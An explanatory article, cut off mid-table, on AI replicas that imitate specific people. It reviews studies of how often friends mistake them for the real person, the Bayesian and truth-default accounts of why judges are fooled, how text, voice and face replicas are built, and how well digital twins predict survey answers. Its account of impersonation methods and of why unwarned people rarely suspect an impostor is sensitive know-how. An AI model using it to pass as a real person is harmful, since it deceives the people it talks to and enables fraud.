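# AI impersonation of specific people: how convincing it is, what it knows, and how it is detected

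## What is a synthetic replica, and when does one convince?

A synthetic replica is an AI system that writes, speaks or appears as a specific person. It may answer messages in that person's style, speak in a copy of their voice (a voice clone), or show their face on a video call. Some people run a replica of themselves for tasks such as answering more e-mail than they could alone. Others may want one to rehearse a job interview, to preserve the way a dead relative talked, or to commit fraud.

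*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) gave an early definition of such systems, describing a mimetic model as one that learns from a specific person's data and simulates that person's behaviour in new situations. By then, researchers had trained chess engines to play like particular players and language models to write like particular authors. The paper treats deepfakes in the usual sense, such as forged video clips, separately because they show a fixed performance prepared beforehand. The term synthetic replica covers both mimetic models and deepfakes, since the recipient of a forged voice message and the user of a chatbot face the same doubt about who is there.

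The *target* is the real person whom the replica imitates. The *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys the replica, and may be the target, an employer or a stranger. The *judge* is the person who encounters the replica and decides, knowingly or not, whether it is the target. For example, someone who replies to a message from a friend's account has decided, usually without noticing, that the friend wrote it.

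### Seeming human, seeming to be the target, being faithful

A replica can seem human, seem to be the target, and be faithful to the target, but success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others.

The Turing test measures whether a machine seems human. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Jones and Bergen in which judges took GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to play a persona, for the human in 73% of games. The judges had no particular person in mind, so the figure does not measure whether the model could convince someone that it was their friend.

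Faithfulness, or *fidelity*, is how closely a replica matches what the target would have said or done. Researchers can measure it without a judge by asking the replica and the target the same questions. They often use digital twins, which are language models given one person's data and asked to answer new questions as that person would. Wellyanto and colleagues report a large test by Peng and colleagues, who built twins from more than 500 survey answers per person. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. One reason was weak *individuation*. A twin can resemble people similar to the target but miss what makes the target different from them.

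Whether a replica seems to be the target depends on who is judging it. The judge cannot look up what the target would have said, so they compare the replica with their own impression of the target, formed from memories, reputation and guesswork. They can therefore accept an inaccurate reply that fits this impression or reject an accurate one that doesn't.

*LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) shows the first of these on a large scale. The researchers took 520 answers that public figures had given on the BBC debate programme *Question Time* and had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each question as the same speaker, using only the opening paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article. A representative sample of 948 British adults, unaware that a machine had written any of the answers,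 rated the imitations as more authentic than the originals. Yet the raters who compared the two versions found about half of the pairs dissimilar in content. The researchers examined 50 of those dissimilar pairs and found that the two answers took different stances in 13. Authenticity ratings were not notably related to whether the content matched.

When Herbold and colleagues attributed real answers to randomly chosen public figures, the answers' authenticity ratings fell, so raters did compare the words with some idea of the speaker. But they read isolated answers and could not ask follow-up questions. The imitations also tended to address questions that the real panellists dodged, which may explain part of their advantage.

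The opposite failure also happens. In the study by Wellyanto and colleagues, a replica of the lead author mentioned the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian temple in a New York museum. A friend of the author grew suspicious because he did not know whether the author had ever been to New York. The author himself could have raised the same suspicion by mentioning the temple.

### A man imitating a woman

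Imitation tests began with one human posing as another. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to say which is the woman. The players' answers are typed so that their voices don't identify them. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. If asked about the length of his hair, he might describe a shingled cut with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought truthful answers were probably her best strategy. She can add that she is the woman and that the interrogator should ignore the other player, but this doesn't help because the man can say the same.

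Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as with the man. The machine is therefore judged against how often a human impostor succeeds. The version most people now know as the Turing test has no human impostor, and the judge has to tell a human from a machine.

Wellyanto and colleagues brought the impostor back in their Personal Imitation Game. The judge knows the target personally, whereas Turing's interrogator needed only a general idea of women. The judge chats with the target and an impostor in the same chat room for up to ten minutes. They discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The topic is meant to give them something to talk about and to discourage questions that would end the game at once, for example what the judge gave the target for a birthday.

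### The judge's reasoning as a formula

The woman's useless protest and the forbidden birthday question lie at two ends of one scale. A message counts as evidence only to the extent that the genuine person and an impostor differ in how likely they are to send it. The rule for combining such evidence is Bayes' theorem. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper on code-breaking that an editor later typeset from the declassified manuscript, called it the factor principle. For a judge who wonders whether a sender is genuine, it takes this form:

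**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio 1 × likelihood ratio 2 × …**

The odds are the probability that the sender is the target divided by the probability that the sender is an impostor. Prior odds are the judge's odds before reading the messages, and posterior odds are the judge's odds afterwards. Each likelihood ratio is the probability of a message if the sender is the target, divided by its probability if the sender is an impostor. A message with a ratio of 1, such as the woman's protest, leaves the odds unchanged.

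The following figures are invented for illustration. A judge starts with odds of 20 to 1 that the sender is genuine. Three slightly odd messages arrive, each half as likely to come from the target as from an impostor. Then the sender gives a wrong answer about a trip the judge and the target took together. The judge thinks the target would make such a mistake one time in a hundred and an impostor one time in two, a ratio of 0.02.

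| Evidence (illustration) | Likelihood ratio | Odds of "genuine" | Probability of "genuine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | – | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| First odd message | 0.5 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Second odd message | 0.5 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| Third odd message | 0.5 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| Wrong answer about the trip | 0.02 | 0.05 to 1 | 5% |

After three odd messages, the judge still believes the replica is the real person. One wrong fact then moves the odds to 20 to 1 against, the same effect as between five and six more odd messages.

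Every ratio in the table depends on what the judge believes about the target. If the judge misremembers the trip, a correct answer gets the ratio of 0.02 and the judge rejects the real person. If the sender invents a story about a holiday the judge knows nothing about, the judge has no reason to think it more likely to come from the target than from an imitator, so the ratio stays near 1. Even a real habit of the target's can count against the sender. Friends who talked to the replica built by Wellyanto and colleagues recognised the author's style but complained of too many emojis and of one greeting that appeared three times in the same format. The author might well have used that greeting once, but an imitator was more likely to repeat it identically three times.

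Shared experience has also helped people identify the real person. One friend who correctly picked the author said he chose him because he had mentioned New Orleans, where they had held a bachelor party. The replica had access to the same exchange but did not take up the reference.

Multiplying the factors requires two conditions that real conversations often fail to meet. Turing multiplied them only where the pieces of evidence were independent of one another, both if the theory was true and if it was false. Three odd messages from a friend typing on a train have the same cause, so a judge who counts each as separate evidence will become too suspicious. Turing also warned that there may be "other theories not yet suggested". Odds that compare only "genuine" with "impostor" leave out other possibilities, such as the target's partner using the same phone or the target joking.

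### Belief by default

The formula sets out how a judge should weigh evidence, but psychologists dispute whether people reason this way. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare two accounts. In one, people reason in a Bayesian way from the available information. In the other, *truth-default theory*, people ordinarily do not weigh the evidence at all. The two accounts still make many of the same predictions about behaviour.

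*Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (Levine, 2014) first outlined the second account. People presume that others are honest, and by extension that others are who they say they are, until something prompts them to consider deception. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) calls such a prompt a trigger. Without one, people believe true and false messages alike. This habit serves them well because most communication is honest and suspicion takes effort.

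Levine's favourite example is the assistant whom psychologists often plant in an experiment to pose as another participant. He says the real participants almost never suspect this, and he puts their accuracy near zero. His estimate comes from professional experience, not a measured rate, but it is relevant to replicas because, unlike most lie-detection studies, it directly concerns false identity.

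Participants do slightly better when asked to look for lies. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* summarises Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, in which people judged 54% of statements correctly. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies, so they leaned towards belief even when asked to look for lies. Levine recalls from his own experiments that explicit warnings reduce this tendency but don't remove it. Warned people catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths.

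The judge's starting odds matter a great deal in this illustration. A judge in a laboratory who knows that one of two senders is an impostor starts at even odds. The same three odd messages then bring the odds to 8 to 1 against "genuine", before anyone mentions the trip. A judge at home who starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of "genuine" would still favour it by 2.5 to 1 after both the odd messages and the wrong answer. Truth-default theory implies an even wider gap, because the judge at home may not treat the odd messages as evidence at all.

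A warned judge can also look for stronger evidence. Levine argues that people detect lies much better by checking statements against what they know than by relying on the speaker's manner. A friend can do this by asking about a shared trip, but has no reason to ask unless warned. Wellyanto and colleagues conclude that their test is harder for a replica than everyday use, where a replica that withstands the test would probably pass more easily.

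Some evidence suggests that people are less trusting online. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis with more than 190,000 participants, who more often rejected true information than accepted falsehoods. But that work concerns misinformation, and doubting a health claim from an unknown website is very different from doubting that a message from a sister's account is from her.

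### How to read a pass rate

The *pass rate* is the share of encounters in which judges mistake the replica for the target. Whether a given pass rate counts as a success depends on the test.

In a two-way choice, the judge meets the target and the replica together and has to pick one. A judge who cannot tell them apart will pick the replica half the time, so a replica that reaches this chance level of 50% is indistinguishable from the target under the conditions of the test. In the experiment by Wellyanto and colleagues, friends chose the replica over the author in 7 of 20 games, or 35%. Twenty games are too few to tell whether the replica falls well short of the author or equals him.

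The opponent also matters. The same replica won 7 of 10 games against a friend imitating the author. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that beating a human impostor, beating the target and being indistinguishable from the target are three separate claims, and neither of their rates differs reliably from chance.

In a one-to-one chat, the judge talks to a single partner and decides whether it is the real person. A score of 50% has no special meaning in this test, because a replica could score anywhere from 0% to 100% depending on how readily the judge believes any partner. The useful comparison is with how often judges believe the real person under the same conditions. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), judges who knew the target and the study's purpose held three-minute chats of this kind. They believed the real person in 70.53% of chats and the best replica in 44.44%, which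 puts the replica about 26 points below the real person.

Those two rates also show how strong the judge's verdict is as evidence. A verdict of "genuine" was about 1.6 times as likely when the partner was the real person as when it was the replica. A rejection was about 0.53 times as likely for the real person as for the replica, which makes it barely stronger evidence than one slightly odd message in the illustration.

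The result also depends on what the judges had to decide. In the study by Shi and colleagues, judges chose between an AI and the person they knew, so a replica could fail by sounding like a machine even if it had the target's opinions and memories right. In the Personal Imitation Game, the judges believed that both players were human, and 14 of the 20 participants said afterwards that they had not suspected an AI. A low pass rate there is therefore better evidence of how closely the replica resembled the individual.

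Neither measure applies directly to ordinary life, where nobody has warned the judge. If hardly anyone suspects a research assistant who poses as a fellow participant, a replica that goes unsuspected has not shown much skill. It would be fairer to compare the replica with a human impostor in the same position, as Turing did.

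## How is a replica made from what a person has left behind?

A text replica starts as a general language model, a system that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training on a very large body of writing makes the model good at ordinary conversation but gives it little or no information about most people. Its likeness to the target comes from whatever the training text included about them, records the operator supplies, and guesses based on the kind of person they are.

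### Memory, records and guesses

A model can imitate public figures with little help because they leave so many speeches, interviews and articles online, a point also made in *Catch Me If You Can?* by Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025). In the *Question Time* imitations by Herbold and colleagues, the model was given only a paragraph of biography, and everything else came from its training or from guesswork. The operator cannot look up what the model has learned about a person, because training does not store it in a separate file. It adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, which together determine how likely each next word is. The weights also hold nothing about a politician more recent than the training text.

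To replicate a private person, the operator needs that person's records. In the study by Wellyanto and colleagues, the lead author's replica drew on 434,085 messages from 4,637 conversations between 2013 and 2024. He also added a personality questionnaire, notes on his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography that took him an hour to write. Other researchers have given a model two hours of interview transcripts. *CloneMem* (2026), a test of memory systems for AI clones, also lists diaries, social media posts and e-mails as possible material.

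Such archives represent the two sides of a conversation unevenly. The author had sent only 38.9% of the messages in his archive. The two dating apps he used exported only his own messages, so his replies appear without the messages he was answering.

A replica fills gaps in its training text and the records with guesses. *MemoryForge* (2026) does this deliberately, generating a lifetime of plausible autobiographical memories from a brief description of a persona. This suits an invented character, but if the description is of a real person, the memories are those of someone similar rather than their own.

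Language models also guess without being told to. In one chat from the experiment by Shi and colleagues, a friend of the target talked to a replica that had learned the target's texting style but had no memory records. When they discussed the first expensive thing they had ever bought, the replica said it had bought a 4K camera and later sold it. The friend could not remember the target being into photography, but still decided that the partner was human and rated its humanness 6 out of 7.

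An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives some idea of how well language models can imitate a person without samples of their writing. The models rewrote texts by 400 everyday authors from a summary of the content, with or without samples. The researchers then used authorship verification software, which judges from style whether two texts have the same author. Without samples, the software attributed about 85% of the imitated e-mails to the real author. With five samples, it attributed about 96%. The 85% figure is probably due more to the summary and to how alike business e-mails are than to any likeness to the author. For personal blogs, the software attributed only 8% to 10% of imitations to the real author without samples and 17% to 21% with them.

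### Samples in the prompt

At each step, a language model calculates the probability of the next token:

**P(next token | text so far, weights)**

An operator can change either the text that the model continues or the model's weights. Prompting changes only the text: the operator writes an instruction to reply as the target and adds some of the target's messages, and the model continues in the style of those messages.

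Prompting a model with samples of a person's writing copies surface habits more readily than tone. Shi and colleagues gave their prompted models an excerpt of 15 to 38 messages from a real chat. The best of these models picked up abbreviations and emojis, but all of them wrote too enthusiastically, and judges noticed. When Wang and colleagues prompted models with five samples, the software accepted about 95% or more of the imitated news articles and e-mails, but only 50% to 66% of the imitated internet forum posts, depending on the model.

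Adding more samples did not help much. Wang and colleagues saw little change between two samples and ten. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested up to 20 excerpts per author and got the best results with five. The researchers suspect that further excerpts add little about the author's style and may exceed the length of input the model can handle well.

### Retrieval and layered memory

Ten years of a person's messages will not fit into most prompts, and most of the messages are irrelevant to any given question. The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the usual solution, retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds the relevant records and adds them to the language model's prompt.

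The simplest search counts shared words. A more flexible kind uses an encoder, a smaller network that turns each passage into a vector, or list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system encodes the archive in advance. When a message arrives, the system encodes that too and compares it with every stored passage, usually by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

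**similarity = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)**

Here q is the vector of the new message and m is the vector of a stored passage. A value near 1 means the vectors point in almost the same direction. The system can therefore match a question about living in a small town with an old complaint that nothing ever happens at home, even though they share no important words.

Retrieval needs no training, but according to *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026), the search takes time and the results take up room in the prompt. In the replica built by Wellyanto and colleagues, retrieved messages made up about 25,000 of the 31,000 tokens in each prompt, while the autobiography took up 3,300.

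Shi and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval, which looks for similar passages, often returned disjointed or outdated memories without the context needed to make sense of them. They therefore had a language model summarise the archive in three layers. The bottom layer records single experiences taken from conversations. The middle layer combines related experiences, and the top layer describes lasting patterns, such as several years of quiz competitions. During a chat, a second model reads the top layer, picks the patterns relevant to the conversation and retrieves the more detailed memories beneath them.

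*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) organises memory as a web of notes. Each note holds the original text and its date, together with keywords, tags and a short description written by a language model. When a new note arrives, the system looks for similar older notes, links those that belong together and may rewrite their descriptions. For example, a message about moving house could change the descriptions of earlier notes about the old flat. Any mistake the language model makes in a description becomes part of the replica's record of the target's life.

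On personal topics, judges rated Shi and colleagues' replica as most human when it used layered summaries. It averaged 4.17 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.94 with simple retrieval and 3.50 without memory. On general topics, which mainly tested style, the rating fell from 3.48 without memory to 3.19 with layered summaries, partly because the model sometimes forced remembered details into conversations where they did not belong. These differences are small compared with their margins of error. The pass rate also changed little, from 42.11% without memory to 44.44% with it, each with an uncertainty of almost five percentage points.

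The experiments in *CloneMem* also found limits in existing memory systems when they had to follow one person's experiences, feelings and opinions over time.

### Fine-tuning with small added matrices

Fine-tuning changes the weights. Each training example consists of a conversation up to some point and the reply that the target really sent. Training adjusts the weights to increase

**Σ log P(next token of the real reply | conversation and reply so far)**

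summed over all the tokens of all the replies. After thousands of examples, the target's usual length, spelling and greetings become the model's default, and the prompt no longer has to demonstrate them.

Adjusting every weight is expensive, and it produces a complete new model for each person. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method that both Shi and colleagues and later researchers used for replicas. The weights of a model are arranged in large tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves an original matrix W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

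**W = W₀ + BA**

Suppose W₀ has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers, as in the largest model that Hu and colleagues tested. If B has two columns and A has two rows, together they hold 49,152 numbers, about one three-thousandth as many. Their product has the same dimensions as W₀, so it can be added to it. The product can express only a simple kind of change, but Hu and colleagues found that one or two columns could be enough for their tasks. B starts filled with zeros, so the model is initially identical to the general one, and training then moves it towards the examples.

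With one of their settings, Hu and colleagues cut the storage needed for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An operator making replicas of many people can therefore keep one general model and swap in a small set of matrices for each person.

LoRA has a further advantage in imitating individuals, which Hu and colleagues did not test. Shi and colleagues chose LoRA because it preserved the model's general ability to hold a conversation, and they found that the model switched topics at random less often than with full fine-tuning. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages and found that full fine-tuning made the replica substantially worse.

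Even with LoRA, Shi and colleagues' replicas sometimes jumped to another subject or changed their opinion in the middle of a chat. The researchers suspect that the training data is the cause, because real friends often write when something has just happened, and the archive doesn't record what happened.

Fine-tuning a model on a person's writing can nevertheless make its imitation of their style considerably better. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had language models and trained writers imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers with graduate training in creative writing compared the passages without knowing who had produced them. When the models worked from prompts, the readers strongly preferred the human imitations for closeness to the author's style, with an odds ratio of 0.16, where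 1 means no preference. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate model for each of 30 authors on that author's complete works. The odds ratio rose to 8.16, which corresponds to choosing the model's passage about 74% of the time.

That experiment compared the model with human imitators, so the result does not mean that it wrote as the authors would have. Fine-tuning also had far more text than prompting, so comparing the two cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the extra text. In a closely related experiment, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), fine-tuning used on average 583 times as many tokens as prompting.

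### One question, five replies

Guo and colleagues built five replicas of their volunteer from the same small language model. Two of them combine methods, and one question shows how the parts work together: is the volunteer more drawn to the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of smaller ones?

In the version that combines memory with fine-tuning, the archive is already stored as linked notes of the kind Xu and colleagues designed. The system turns the question into a vector and compares it with the notes. It discards weak matches and near-duplicates and keeps up to five notes. One might be an old message in which the volunteer complained about a dull week in his home town. The system then gives the notes and the question to the language model, whose weights include small matrices trained on the volunteer's replies. As the model writes the answer token by token, the notes make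 some opinions more likely, and the matrices make some ways of phrasing them more likely.

The volunteer's own answer was short: big cities, because you meet all kinds of people there. The replicas replied as follows.

| Replica | Reply in substance |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | A tough one, both have their appeal; what about you? |
| Retrieval only | Envies the opportunities, mentions the competition, asks whether the other person likes quiet towns |
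| Memory only | Leans towards big cities but sometimes wants the quiet of a small town |
| Retrieval and fine-tuning | Probably the opportunities, because big cities offer more |
| Memory and fine-tuning | Finds small cities too slow and would rather work elsewhere |

Fine-tuning alone produced a casual reply with no opinion. Retrieval alone and memory alone each produced an opinion, but the replies were longer and more hedged than the volunteer's own. The two versions that combined fine-tuning with retrieval or memory took a side in one to three sentences. People who knew the volunteer ranked the reply from memory and fine-tuning as the most plausible of the five.

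### Style and substance

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern across 60 questions, half of them everyday chat and half about personal opinions. Fine-tuning helped most with the chat, where tone and brevity matter, while retrieval and memory helped more with the opinions. Combining methods worked best overall. The volunteer's acquaintances preferred retrieval with fine-tuning to retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons, and to fine-tuning alone in 61%. They also preferred fine-tuning alone to retrieval alone in 61%.

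The ranking of the methods is better supported than the explanation for it, because the statistical tests compare whole methods. The split between style and opinion rests on a breakdown of the judges' first choices and on examples, one of which partly conflicts with it. Asked about favourite films, the replica with retrieval alone named action and fantasy, while the one with fine-tuning added named science fiction. Both could search the same archive, so retrieval evidently did not settle what the volunteer's taste was, though he may like all three genres.

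Automatic scores, which count the words a reply shares with the volunteer's real one, were also mixed. The combinations led on most of them, but fine-tuning alone scored highest on ROUGE-L, which measures words shared in the same order. Memory alone recovered the largest share of the words in the real replies, at 36%, compared with about 16% once fine-tuning was added. This may be partly because longer replies have more chances to include the right words.

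Other studies offer some support. In the memory tests by Shi and colleagues, results improved on personal topics and fell slightly on general ones. Wang and colleagues found a related effect in prompting. When they chose samples on the same topic as the text to be written, much as a retrieval system would, a program that picks the likeliest authors from a list did worse. For e-mails, it placed the real author among its top five in 36% of cases, compared with 69% when the samples were random. Wang and colleagues think that samples on one topic show too little of the range of a person's style. A replica that relies on retrieval for both opinions and style may therefore find the right opinion in messages that are a poor guide to how the target writes.

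Guo and colleagues studied only one volunteer, with seven acquaintances as judges and a small model released in 2024. A larger model might reproduce more of a person's style from the prompt alone.

### How much material it takes

Shi and colleagues trained the same small model on three amounts of data and gave each version the layered memory.

| Replica | Messages from | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
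| Best prompted model, no fine-tuning | – | 25.00% |
| 500 training examples | 2023–2025 | 25.43% |
| 4,000 training examples | 2020–2025 | 35.14% |
| About 13,000 training examples | 2015–2025 | 44.44% |

The pass rate rose with each step. Shi and colleagues write that models trained on only 500 examples could exceed the best prompted ones, but the two are effectively tied in their table, where the difference is less than half a point and each figure is uncertain by about four. The tie is still notable because the prompted model was a leading commercial system of its time, while the fine-tuned one was small enough to train cheaply. The larger training sets also reached further back in time, so part of the improvement may come from covering a longer period of the person's life rather than from having more examples.

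Guo and colleagues started with the volunteer's most recent year of messages and extended the history year by year to ten. The replies grew more similar to the real ones up to about eight years, after which similarity levelled off and declined slightly. Older messages may describe opinions and habits that the volunteer had since dropped. This result rests entirely on automatic text-similarity scores for one person. No acquaintance compared an eight-year replica with a one-year replica, and a friend might value an old shared memory that does not raise the similarity score.

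Chakrabarty and colleagues found no relation between the size of a novelist's collected works and how often readers preferred the fine-tuned imitation. This is probably because even the smallest collection contained whole books, while 500 chat replies of about 20 tokens each total only about 10,000 tokens of the target's own writing. The readers also judged only style and writing quality, not facts about the author's life. More material may keep improving what a replica can say about the target's life long after it stops improving how the replica sounds.

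### Voices and faces

Voice cloning applies the same ideas to sound. An encoder that has learned to tell thousands of speakers apart turns a recording of the target into a short list of numbers called a speaker embedding. The embedding captures what stays the same from sentence to sentence, such as pitch range and timbre, and leaves out the words. A speech generator then takes the embedding and the text to be spoken, and produces speech that fits both. Engineers say that the embedding conditions the generator.

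The generator has learned how speech works from many other people, so a short recording can be enough for a recognisable copy. This reliance on other speakers also causes some errors. If the recording contains only calm speech, the generator has to guess from speakers with similar voices how the target would laugh or shout. Some newer generators skip the separate description and continue the recording in the same voice, much as a prompted language model continues sample messages. With more recordings, an operator can also fine-tune the generator on the target.

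Live voice conversion starts from a performer's speech instead of text. The system separates what the performer says, and usually the melody and timing, from the sound of the performer's voice, and then rebuilds the speech in the target's voice. It works on short slices of sound to keep the delay small, but shorter slices give it less context for each sound, which can lower the quality. The converted speech keeps the performer's choice of words and largely keeps their pauses and emphasis.

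Face swapping relies on a similar separation. For each frame of video, the system extracts the performer's expression, head position and lighting, generates the target's face with those properties and blends it into the picture. The hair, body and background usually remain the performer's. Face animation makes a picture of the target move, either by copying movements from a performer's video or by shaping the lips to match a speech recording. One photograph does not show the teeth or the far side of the head, so the system fills these in based on other faces.

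Live conversion weakens the distinction McIlroy-Young and colleagues drew between replicas that respond to new situations and deepfakes that show a prepared performance. A performer with a converted voice and face can answer anything, though only with what the performer knows about the target. If a language model supplies the words instead, the system must also recognise the other person's speech, write a reply and turn it into sound, and each stage adds delay. The text replica by Wellyanto and colleagues, which used a 2024 model, took about 11 seconds to write a reply, which looks like typing time in a chat but is a long silence on the phone.

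## What does a replica not know about the person?

A language model always produces a next word, so it replies even when neither its weights nor the records in its prompt contain the answer. The reply usually reads as smoothly as one based on a record, which makes the limits of a replica's knowledge hard to see in a single conversation.

### Four kinds of gap

| Gap | Example | Who could notice a mistake |
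|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | An opinion of a neighbour that the target has never written down | The target, perhaps close family |
| After the records end | A job the target started last month | Anyone in recent contact |
| Shared only by target and judge | What the two of them said on a walk | That judge |
| Known to the model but not to the target | The correct answer to a statistics puzzle | Anyone who knows what the target tends to get wrong |

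Most of a person's life is never recorded. People who share a kitchen don't message each other about where the plates are, and many opinions about relatives stay unwritten. The kind of record also matters, because a work mailbox shows how someone declines a meeting but contains little about what they fear.

Records also usually end on the day the operator copied them. A replica may still describe the target as holding a job they have since left, because nothing in the prompt marks the message about that job as out of date.

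Much of what a person and their friend both know comes from time spent together and was never written down. Even when a record exists, the replica may fail to use it, as happened with the New Orleans bachelor party in the experiment by Wellyanto and colleagues. Only someone who shares these memories can test a replica on them, which is why some identity checks rely on an agreed secret.

A model can also have information that the target lacks. Its training text covers more medicine, law and statistics than any one person has learned, and instructing the model to speak as the target doesn't remove that information.

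### Invention and vagueness

A judge might ask where the target spent last summer when the records contain nothing about it. If the records describe a keen hiker, the replica may invent a holiday in a particular mountain range because that is a likely continuation. If the model's training favoured cautious answers, the replica may instead give a reply that would suit almost anyone, such as "nothing special, mostly work".

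The replica that claimed to have bought a 4K camera invented a fact, and the one that called both large and small cities appealing avoided taking a position. An invented fact is risky mainly when the judge was present for the events in question. A vague answer is safer on any single question, but a friend who expects a firm opinion may notice when the replica doesn't give one, especially if this happens repeatedly.

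An invented fact also has to stay the same. During a chat, the model can stay consistent because the earlier messages remain in the prompt. In a new chat, it may invent a different holiday unless the operator has saved the first one.

Models that play fictional or historical characters have the same difficulty. A model playing a seventeenth-century sailor can give him a home port that no source mentions, or explain how germs cause disease, which he would not have known. An invented home port does no harm in fiction, but a living target's friends may recognize an invented detail as false.

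### Interviews with 1,052 people

Digital twins give the best measurements of what a model can know about an individual, because each twin's answers can be compared with the real person's. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built an AI voice interviewer that spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and views on social issues, and improvised follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words.

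The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family. They also filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they did all of this again. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript in its prompt and asked it the survey questions.

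The first version of the study reported a score of 85%, which is easy to misread. It is a ratio:

**relative accuracy = share of answers the twin matches / share of answers the person repeats two weeks later**

The twins built from interviews matched people's answers 85% as well as the people themselves did. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI personality clones, compares this with about 70% for twins built from demographics alone, and estimates that the interview adds roughly 15 percentage points.

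Later versions put it lower. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, quote a revision with 83% for interviews and 74% for demographics. In the current revision, for which Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model of 2026, the ratios come to about 87% and 76%. That revision also gives the plain share of survey answers matched:

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
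|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A twin built from demographics did hardly better than a rule that gives everybody the most common answer. That rule cannot tell people apart, but it matches their answers about three-quarters as often as they match their own when asked again. Interview and survey answers together close about 65% of the gap between the demographic twins and the participants' own repeat answers, so they carry a good deal of information about individuals. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Park says interviews have an advantage because they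 contain idiosyncrasies, so the model has less need to generalise from race.

People's inconsistency also limits what anyone could know about them. One answer in five changed within two weeks, and even a complete archive could not show with certainty how someone will answer a question on which they waver. A twin can still match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. Someone who chooses answer A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, will agree with themselves on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), while a twin that always answers A will be right 80% of the time.

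### From 500 old questions to new ones

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) made a public dataset, *Twin-2K-500*, for the same purpose. They asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions in four rounds, which took an average of 2.42 hours per person. The questions covered personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and a series of classic experiments on errors of judgement. The researchers held back 88 questions to test the twins and repeated those questions to the participants in the last round, two weeks after the third. People's two sets of answers agreed with an accuracy of 81.72%.

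Accuracy in this dataset gives partial credit for a near miss:

**accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale**

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83.3%. The twins' average accuracy was about 72%, which is 88% of the participants' own consistency.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) questions both of these results. Nobody had compared the Twin-2K-500 twins with twins built from demographics alone, and both projects had tested their twins largely on well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the language model's training data. The paper also objects that outsiders could not see how far Park and colleagues' interviews overlapped with the test questions. The current revision of Park and colleagues' study describes a procedure for removing survey questions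 that substantially overlapped with the interview, which partly answers this objection.

Peng and colleagues then invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, fixing the outcomes and main measures before collecting the answers. The 164 outcomes included attitudes to hiring by algorithm, willingness to share misinformation and reactions to targeted advertising. Each twin was a general model, GPT-4.1, with all of one person's earlier answers in its prompt, about 128,000 characters.

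| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (the language model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629 because of partial credit, so 0.748 is much less impressive than it sounds. The language model achieved most of the improvement from 0.629 to 0.748 without any information about the person. The 0.002 difference between the full twins and the demographic twins is not statistically significant.

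### Accurate answers that tell nobody apart

The two columns measure different things and can differ a lot. In an invented example, five people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5. One set of twins answers 3 for everybody, and another gives an answer one point above each person's own.

| | Ana | Ben | Cem | Dee | Eli | Accuracy | Ranks the people correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
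| Real answers | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | – | – |
| Twins that all answer 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 90% | No |
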